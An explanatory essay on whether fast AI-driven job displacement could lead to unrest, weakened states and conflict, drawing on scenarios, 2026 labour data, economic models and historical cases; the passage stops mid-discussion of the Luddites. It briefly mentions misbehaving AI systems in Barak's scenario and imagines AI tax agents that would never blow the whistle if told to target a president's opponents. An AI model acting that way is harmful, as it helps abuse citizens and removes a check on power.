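# Could fast economic disruption from AI lead to desperate competition, unrest and weakened states?

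## What the scenario claims and who has described it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and draft documents, work that employers used to pay only people to do, and the companies that build these systems expect the list to grow. Labour economists study what happens to workers when machines take over tasks. Some writers argue that if the change came very fast and reached most of the economy, people would lose their livelihoods before societies could adjust, governments would lose the money and authority to help them, and people and states would fight over whatever still had value. These questions belong to macrostrategy, the study of how large present-day developments affect humanity's long-run prospects.

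Few of these writers set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI replaces work faster than the people who did that work find new work.
2. Incomes fall for many people at once, and unrest rises.
3. Governments collect less revenue and lose authority, so that they can neither support the people who have lost out nor keep order.
4. People, firms and states compete for the things AI has not made plentiful: energy, land, computer chips, and political or military position. In the worst version, states go to war.

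Each step in the scenario can fail even if the one before it happens. People can lose their jobs without rioting, a frightened government can respond to riots by growing stronger, and a treasury that loses revenue from taxes on wages can tax something else.

The first step concerns a *rapid transition*, meaning economic change that takes years rather than the decades earlier technological revolutions took. *Displacement* means people losing work because a machine has taken over their tasks, and *absorption* means their moving into other paid work. The gap between the two rates matters because an economy can displace many workers with little lasting harm if it absorbs them nearly as fast. In the second step, *unrest* means collective action outside normal politics, from mass protest and riot to armed revolt, so it excludes voting for an angry candidate.

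*State capacity* is a government's ability to raise revenue, keep order and carry out its decisions, and *state weakening* is a lasting fall in that ability. A change of government, even a violent one, is not state weakening if the new rulers can still tax and police the country. The revenue half of the third step depends on the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. A government that relies on taxing wages loses income when that share falls, unless the economy grows enough to make up for it. If it came to rely on revenue from a few giant data centres instead, it would resemble a *rentier state*, which gets its money mainly from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work.

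Competition in the fourth step is mainly over *fixed factors*, inputs such as land whose supply can hardly grow when their price rises. *Desperate competition*, a descriptive label rather than a particular author's term, means that people, groups or states fight over resources because they expect to lose their livelihood or security otherwise. Two firms bidding against each other for chips are ordinary rivals, since the loser keeps its money. States also face a *commitment problem* when a deal would suit both sides but one side cannot assure the other that it will keep the deal after growing stronger.

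### How the scenario differs from AI takeover

The sequence above could happen without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The systems could do exactly what their owners ask, and the damage would come from what people then do to one another. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, survey scenarios that range from human extinction after a takeover to "post-scarcity", an economy of unprecedented growth and abundance. Desperate competition falls between those extremes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, leaves room for such middle cases. It rejects the idea that everything depends on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and argues that societies will have other problems to prepare for as well if AI compresses decades of technological development into years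 or months.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives perhaps the most concrete recent version, which he calls the "hot mess", in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). In his scenario, people blame AI for large job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a limited attack, and the United States government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first.

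Barak's families of scenario overlap. In this one, a few misbehaving AI systems feed the rumours but never take over. His story leaves out the third step, state weakening. The US government stays solvent and tightens its control, which is part of what frightens Beijing. So lost jobs could lead to war without the state weakening first. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will go badly in this tangled way, but he thinks a good outcome is more likely than not and expects rapid growth to pay for a larger safety net.

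### Molecular manufacturing, 1991 to 2008

Much of the argument predates modern AI and was earlier made about molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology that would build products atom by atom at very low cost. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) imagines how rival economic blocs might race for it. An isolated and defensive Japan builds the first working device in a government-funded laboratory and keeps the methods secret, hoping to end its dependence on foreign food and raw materials. Europe follows, also in secret, and the United States joins a year later with money from the Department of Defense. Military planners on all sides find more and more ways the leading power could safely disarm or destroy the others before their defences are ready. The great powers have been allies for years and none is especially hostile, but quarrels over trade in the old, dying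 industries undermine cooperation over the new one, and commercial secrecy turns into military secrecy. The story ends while negotiations are still under way.

The powers in the 1991 scenario race out of rivalry and fear of being second, not because their people are hungry. In the opening of the same chapter, also on the Foresight Institute site, the three authors judge a mid-twenty-first-century world of poverty very unlikely. The scenario therefore supports the last step of the sequence but gives little support to the first three. In a paper from the Foresight Institute archive, Mark Gubrud extended the military half of the argument to AI. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that weapons production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each would feel pressure to start its build-up before the other.

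The economic half of the scenario came from Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think tank. In April 2003 the center published a list of 11 risks, including an unstable arms race between two nations, according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). Treder's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) then linked the arms race to lost livelihoods. He argued that a third world war had been prevented by the certainty that a nuclear attacker would also be destroyed and by nations' dependence on one another's trade, and that molecular manufacturing would undermine both. In his account, a country able to make everything it needs would have less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours, who would struggle to judge its strength if it could prototype weapons cheaply and in secret.

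Treder also considered the damage within countries. He asked what would become of the millions of jobs in a steel industry worth over $700 billion, and of the nearly 300,000 Americans who made semiconductors, once people could produce better materials and electronics at home. China relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he thought economic turmoil there could spark violent struggles when buyers stopped paying for Chinese goods. The most extreme outcomes he described were coups, civil wars and nations dissolving into hostile tribes. His account contains all four steps of the scenario, two decades before the current debate. IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, from the same circle, comes closest to the phrase "desperate competition", with a passage on trillions of dollars of abundance "and a vicious scramble to own it". Yet Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*,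 listed oppressive worldwide government among the dangers alongside economic disruption and global war, so even they did not think that states could only grow weaker. Their chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), in an Oxford University Press collection, brought their work to a wider academic audience.

These older scenarios are useful for showing how disruption could lead to disorder, but they are poor evidence of how likely that is. Treder called severe disruption and disorder likely without wise planning, but he gave no estimate and no past case in which cheap production had broken up a country. The technology has not arrived, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that later reviewed the field, stressed that there was no consensus on whether it is feasible. The economist Robin Hanson was more careful in *Social Scenarios*. He laid out five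 cases from conservative to radical, each with more assumptions than the last, to show what a radical outcome would require. He regarded the milder variations as more likely.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 bankers, newspapers and Nobel laureates took up similar fears, which futurists had raised earlier. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, said that AI might "go too fast for society", as Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* reported. He said that if driverless vehicles replaced the two million commercial truck drivers in the United States all at once, the drivers' pay might fall from $150,000 a year to $25,000, and there would be civil unrest. He wanted companies to phase the technology in, and governments to pay for retraining, relocation and income support. Dimon treated the link between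 lost income and unrest as obvious and offered no evidence for it. He agreed with his interviewer's objection that earlier American programmes for displaced workers had worked very badly.

A month later the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, companies lay off white-collar workers and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more, while the displaced workers' incomes fall. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the American stock market falls by 38%, according to Fortune (2026), which also covered a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested the memo may have helped cause that week's dip in share prices. Citrini called the memo a thought experiment and not a forecast, according to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns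 of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026), so its numbers deserve little weight as predictions.

The Economist went further in a leader of May 2026, available in the Hindustan Times' reprint, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*. Its editors conceded that the labour-market data did not yet show AI destroying many jobs, but they worried about the political effects. Competition from China eliminated perhaps two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, no more than employers lay off in a typical month, yet in their view it helped to put Donald Trump in office and brought the highest tariffs since the 1930s. White-collar workers have more political influence than factory workers, so a small number of lay-offs might be enough to cause a backlash. Severe disruption, they wrote, could lead to "widespread unrest, even revolution". They also saw the fourth step beginning,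 as AI firms bid up the price of land and energy and wages buy less. The China example is weaker support for the warning of revolution than it looks, because it shows only that modest job losses can change an election and a trade policy through normal politics.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the most prominent warning, a four-sentence statement released on 13 July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement's release, listed more than 200 economists and AI researchers as signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the full text. The statement says that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It says the change could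 bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

Within two days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. They included Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios. The Decoder also named the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, and Korinek himself was on leave at Anthropic at the time. The text could attract such a wide range of people because signing it committed them to little. Every verb is "may" or "could" until the last sentence, which uses "must". John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's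 Hoover Institution, objected to the move to "must" because it called on policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He added that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that the industry's current aim amounts to displacing people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first.

The signatories wrote nothing about unrest, failing governments or war, so their support extends only to taking the scenario's first step seriously. Economists also disagree about that step. A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier found that eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

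AI is advancing much faster than firms are changing. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction cut recent figures by up to a fifth. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a range in which its tests are unreliable. Business use has grown more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above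 $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

### Four answers

Optimistic and pessimistic views about AI's effect on jobs are often compatible. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. When an optimistic conclusion about employment was paired with a pessimistic one, the two were incompatible in 37% of cases, compared with 82% for conclusions about human extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate in few hands, whether displacement will correct itself without policy, and how much instability a beneficial transition can justify. Podcast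 guests are not a representative sample, and the models had to infer many unstated premises, but the finding suggests that much of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, which evidence can inform.

Writers commonly give four answers to whether the full sequence would occur. Some expect collapse, with the steps reinforcing one another until governments fail. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, for example, forecasts that AI will undermine existing governments. Others expect abundance, with AI producing so much that fighting over the remainder makes little sense, as Drexler came to argue in later work. A third group expects slow change, with firms adopting AI gradually enough for workers and institutions to keep up. A fourth expects over-strong states, which use AI to watch and control their people so closely that oppression becomes the danger. Barak's example is a tax authority staffed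 by AI agents, which would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a president told them to go after his opponents.

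## How fast jobs disappear and how fast people find new ones

A simple formula links the pace of displacement and absorption to the unemployment rate. Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs in a given month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. If both rates hold steady, unemployment settles at the level where as many people enter it each month as leave it. With u as the unemployment rate, that means s(1 − u) = fu, and so

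u = s / (s + f)

As a hypothetical example, if s is 1.5% and f is 30%, unemployment settles at 4.8%. If AI raises s to 2% and people keep finding jobs at the same rate, it settles at 6.3%, an unpleasant level but one that rich countries have lived through many times. If f also halves to 15%, unemployment reaches 11.8%, higher than any rate the United States recorded between the Second World War and the pandemic.

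The level of unemployment depends only on the ratio of s to f, so halving f raises it as much as doubling s. If s starts at 1.5% and f at 30%, either change takes unemployment to 9.1%. A lower f also makes each spell of unemployment longer. Suppose the two million truck drivers in Jamie Dimon's warning all lost their jobs at once. If 30% of those still looking found work each month, about 235,000 would still be looking after six months. At 15%, about 750,000 would still be looking. Unemployment insurance runs out after roughly six months in most American states.

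A rapid transition would probably increase job losses and also make new jobs harder to find, because people with the same skills would be applying for the same openings at the same time. The American record suggests that the chance of finding a job deserves at least as much attention as layoffs. Robert Shimer, in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (2012), attributed about three quarters of the movement in American unemployment since 1948 to changes in that chance. Other economists attribute more of it to layoffs.

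The formula leaves some people out and doesn't account for pay cuts. A driver who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed, and one who takes a warehouse job at half the pay counts as having found work. A graduate who has never had a job is not included in s, which covers only people who lose jobs.

### Tasks, wages and new work

Economists who study automation usually analyse tasks rather than whole jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks, each done by labour or capital. When machines take over tasks that people used to do, labour's share of income falls, which they call the *displacement effect*. Automation also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, which is the *productivity effect*. Technology also creates new tasks in which people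 have an advantage. This *reinstatement effect* always raises both labour's share of income and the demand for labour.

In an invented example, an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. Automation then cuts the labour share to 54%. Output must grow to about 111 to keep workers' total pay at 60, unless new tasks push their share back up. This is why the two economists worry about mediocre automation, which replaces people without making production much cheaper. When they decomposed American data, they attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth, so the balance had already shifted against workers before language models arrived.

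New kinds of work have nonetheless come to account for much of employment over long periods, though they grow slowly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But in 1990 only 3.8% of labour went into titles added during the 1980s, and in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers, 11.4% went into titles added during the 1990s.

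Much of the new employment also came from new firms. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had an average net loss of almost a million. By 1998, companies started since 1978 employed 42% of workers on payrolls. Esposito and Zhang infer that job losses come early, because established firms already have workflows that AI can shorten, while a new business has to find customers before it hires anyone.

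Their model shows most clearly why speed matters. If a gain in AI efficiency arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Both authors work at the company micro1. The size of the effect depends on their assumption that firms take time to expand. If firms could expand instantly, total hours would not fall. Even if the exact numbers are wrong, the comparison supports the fear that a transition could be harmless at one pace and damaging at another.

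Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less sure that new tasks would replace the work people lose. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can do. They break work into pieces much smaller than a job description, such as reading a sentence or noticing that a student looks confused, and argue that new occupations merely recombine these pieces. Prompt engineering is a new job, but it combines the old skills of deciding what one wants, writing it down and checking the result. If machines can do the pieces, they can do the new job too. Korinek and Suh therefore disagree with Acemoglu and Restrepo about whether people will keep an advantage in some kind of work, which historical counts of job titles can't settle.

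In Korinek and Suh's model, each task has a level of complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine would need for it. Machines can do everything below a certain level and only people can do the rest. Output needs some of every task, so people benefit at first: machines take the easy tasks, production grows, and workers concentrate on the hard tasks, where they are still scarce. With each further round of automation the same workers crowd into fewer tasks, and eventually wages fall. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Workers earn more than machines as long as

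K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

The left side of the inequality is capital per worker, and the right side is the number of automated tasks for each task that still requires a person. Once the inequality fails, some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's wage to what a comparable unit of capital earns. The fall can be sudden. In one illustration, with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

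Saving and investment can prevent this, because more capital per worker keeps the inequality true. The outcome then depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with the building of new machines. If some tasks will always be too complex for machines, wages collapse when machines take over the remaining tasks faster than 18% a year, according to the paper's formula with the parameter values from its simulations. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster. If no task is too complex for machines, wages eventually collapse, however much people save.

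Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, with a long tail left to people | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

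With the paper's parameters, the collapsed wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. In the baseline AGI case, the economy meanwhile settles into growth of 18% a year, so the country becomes very rich while people who live from their work become poor. The "bout of automation" case is perhaps the most relevant to this scenario, because enough human work remains to support good wages eventually, but only after years of low wages. Even under business as usual, wages in the model peak after about ten years if production needs a fixed factor, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of income.

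These simulations show what a wage collapse would require and are not forecasts. The model assumes that everyone always works at whatever wage the market offers, so all the damage appears in pay, whereas in reality some of it would appear as lost jobs. The model also assumes that firms use machines for a task as soon as machines can do it, which is the assumption that people who expect slow change dispute most. Societies can also reserve some jobs for people. According to the paper, enough of this "nostalgic" work, such as that of priests and judges, can keep wages growing even after full automation becomes technically possible.

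### What earlier disruptions did to workers

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a long and painful adjustment. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. On these figures, about two generations passed before wages began to catch up, so many workers would not have lived to see the later gains.

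Later historians have weakened this account. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?* (2019), objected that Allen and others had inferred yearly incomes from daily wages without knowing how many days people worked. They used the pay of men on annual contracts instead, and concluded that incomes began growing much earlier, partly because people worked more days per year. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), agreed that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker. But he found that labour's share of income hardly changed, because the prices workers paid had risen relative to the prices of what they produced. He advised economists to look elsewhere for an example of labour-saving technology greatly reducing that share. The pause is still decent evidence that ordinary people can wait decades to benefit from growth, but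 it does little to show that machines caused the delay.

American telephone operators offer a better test, because one company automated one job in different cities at different times. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half the national network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities before and after the changeover. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once, a loss of about 2% of all jobs held by women that age. Employment did not fall among the next cohorts of young women, because they found office and service jobs, some of them new kinds of work. But ten years later, the women who had been operators at the time of the changeover were more likely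 to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

This was an easy case because AT&T automated the operators' work over two decades, and that work was a small part of even young women's employment. Young women entering the labour market could therefore find other jobs, but many existing operators did not find them on equal terms. A technology that affected many office jobs within a few years would remove some of the clerical work that the next cohorts moved into.

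*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, attributes about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports. The paper compares 722 local labour markets, some of which had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture. To separate Chinese supply from changes in American demand, it uses the growth in China's exports of the same goods to other rich countries. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Exposed areas also had more unemployment and more people outside the labour force. Comparisons between places cannot show how many jobs the country lost in total, because cheaper goods may have created jobs elsewhere.

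Standard theory predicted that workers would move to places with jobs or switch industries. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, followed individuals up to 2019 and found that few did either. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services such as health care and retail. Former manufacturing workers seldom moved into those jobs, and on average they did not recover their lost earnings. Local employment can therefore recover even when the workers who were originally hit have permanent losses. As with the telephone operators, younger workers did most of the adjusting, while incumbents suffered most of the losses.

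### The labour market to late 2026

So far AI seems to be hurting young workers' employment more than older workers'. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect and compares employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

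The trouble is in hiring, as employers have taken on fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that separations, meaning workers leaving or losing jobs, fell for young workers in these occupations at least as much as for those in less exposed ones. The declines in hiring were largest where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they use it as an aid. This fits the task model, but the researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the declines.

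These results warrant caution. The difference between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll records. The education result is hard to interpret because AI may be affecting these occupations due to their reliance on knowledge learned at college. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against education being the whole explanation.

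Google economists instead pointed to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but accounting for them barely changes the gap. Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. David Deming of Harvard told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed has linked graduate unemployment to the growth of remote jobs. One possible reason, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), is that training junior staff remotely costs more.

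Employ America, a research group, adds that recent graduates had been losing ground for years before generative AI spread, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose occupations are much less exposed to AI. This is a strong argument against treating AI as the main reason for weak youth employment, but a weaker one against the payroll finding, which concerns the difference between occupations. AI probably did not start the decline in junior hiring, but remote work and interest rates are weaker explanations for why the gap has kept widening into 2026.

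The national figures show no surge in job loss. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. First-time claims for unemployment benefits had just hit their lowest level in more than 57 years, and there were 1.09 openings for every unemployed person. Yet employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the totals for the two previous months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Much of the fall in unemployment comes from the workforce shrinking as older people retire and the government restricts immigration. The share of working-age people who have or want a job slipped to 61.8%, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft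 baut Stellen ab* (2026).

The AI boom is also creating jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reported that spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the figure a year before. Construction firms and factories, which had cut jobs in 2025, together added about 196,000 in the first ten months of 2026. No one knows how many of those jobs will last after construction ends.

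Nobody directly counts layoffs caused by AI. The closest measure is a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts. By the end of October 2026, employers had cited AI for 121,401 cuts that year, about a fifth of the total and more than twice the number for all of 2025, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). In May, employers announced 97,006 cuts and gave AI as the leading reason, according to Revell's *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). They cited it for about 40% of that month's cuts, but by October the monthly number attributed to AI had dropped to 1,265.

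According to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the Challenger figures, employers announced more job cuts in November, and AI was the second most common reason they gave, but announcements for the first eleven months were still 41% below those of 2025. Between January and October, employers attributed an average of about 12,000 cuts a month to AI, well under 1% of ordinary monthly layoffs. The tally could overstate AI's effect, because companies may prefer to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It could also understate the effect, because companies that quietly leave vacancies unfilled aren't counted.

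Employers' accounts are also mixed. An OECD survey found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). This does not show that AI leads to hiring, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. Nearly half of the employers that made AI-related cuts said younger workers had suffered more than experienced ones.

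Low unemployment is less reassuring when employers are neither firing nor hiring much, because a sudden wave of layoffs could then raise it more sharply. As an invented example, an economy with a job-loss rate (s) of 1.5% and a job-finding rate (f) of 36% has 4% unemployment, and so does one with s at 1% and f at 24%. If layoffs raise s to 2% in both, unemployment rises to 5.3% in the first economy and 7.7% in the second.

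### How quickly firms will adopt AI

The best-known argument against expecting such a wave is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these steps can happen only as fast as institutions can change, and that the process could take decades in work where errors are dangerous.

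Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around many small motors, which took roughly forty years. If AI follows the same course, job losses would be gradual enough for retirement and ordinary job changes to absorb much of them.

Adoption surveys seem to count against this view. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of American adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, against 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now put use among American workers at close to half. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users is a poor guide to how much they use it. In the 2024 survey, AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.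 A chatbot is also free or cheap and needs no new equipment, whereas an early personal computer cost a large part of a month's pay or more. This explains why people took up AI faster than computers, but it also means that the cost of hardware is mostly gone as a barrier to adoption.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that today's tools spread slowly because each company has to build its work around them, but that a capable enough AI agent would join a company as a remote employee does, reading the documents and using the same software as everyone else. Firms might then skip the long reorganisation, and the effect on office work could come abruptly after years of modest change. If he is right, slow adoption so far gives little warning of how fast later changes could be. Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles would still matter, since firms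 using AI employees would still face questions of liability, and much of what experienced staff know is not in any document.

The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than Aschenbrenner's. Esposito and Zhang examined American job creation and job losses through the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. They point out that their model predicts this result when adoption is gradual, but that it would also appear if AI had no effect on payrolls. Capable agents are also recent, and a few quarters of data cannot rule out the abrupt change Aschenbrenner describes.

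Slow adoption protects young people less than it protects people who already have jobs. An employer needs a working system before it can safely replace an experienced employee, but it can stop recruiting juniors just because it expects to need fewer of them. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the layoff figures, made a similar point about budgets in April. He said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for them is going to AI, International Business Times reported.

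## When lost livelihoods lead to unrest

People who lose their work usually don't riot. When the flax mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their wages. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village and reported in *Marienthal* (1933) that it had become quieter. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. People took less part in politics, and men with nowhere to go walked more slowly. Steven Rosenstone found a similar pattern among Americans in *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982). Unemployed and poor people were less likely to vote, probably because getting by took up their time and attention.

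Hardship can also lead people to harm themselves. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that suicide and related causes of death rose more in the American counties most exposed to Chinese imports, especially among white men. If AI took away many people's work, the most likely result for most of them would therefore be withdrawal and illness. Unrest would require other conditions as well, but only a minority would have to take part.

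### From hardship to collective action

Theories of unrest usually include four factors besides hardship: a grievance, someone to blame, the means to organise, and a belief that normal politics will not help.

People have a grievance when they feel they have lost something they were owed. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Ted Gurr used the term *relative deprivation* for the gap between what people think they deserve and what they expect to get. An accountant who loses a career after training for it for years may feel this gap more than a family that has always been poor.

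Blame helps explain why some economic shocks lead to riots and others don't. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, in *Going to Extremes* (2016), studied 20 rich countries since 1870. Violent riots roughly doubled after financial crises, and far-right parties gained votes, but ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. The three economists suggest that people see a recession as bad luck and a financial crisis as the fault of bankers and politicians. People might also blame AI companies for job losses, since a few well-known companies build the systems and their leaders have publicly predicted the losses.

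Organising is hard even for angry people. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): everyone shares the benefit if a protest succeeds, but only those who take part risk arrest, so each person would rather let others go. The risk shrinks as the crowd grows. Mark Granovetter built a model around this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. If F(r) is the share of people willing to riot when a share r is already rioting, the riot stops growing when

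F(r) = r

Suppose one person in a crowd of 100 would riot alone, another would join one rioter, another would join two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would join one rioter needed two instead, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds are almost equally angry, so you couldn't tell from a survey of their opinions which one was about to riot. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that unrest will or won't happen.

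People also have to believe that disorder might help them when petitions, courts and elections will not. People who think nothing will help tend to withdraw, as many did in Marienthal.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites, skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and north between 1811 and 1816, had all four. Nottinghamshire knitters mainly objected to employers who used wide frames and untrained workers to make cheap, shoddy stockings, while Yorkshire cloth finishers attacked machines that did their work. They knew who owned the machines, and their trades already had clubs and customs that helped them keep secrets. Unions were illegal, and in 1809 Parliament had repealed old laws that protected the finishers. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot" because workers who could not lawfully strike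 used them to put pressure on employers.

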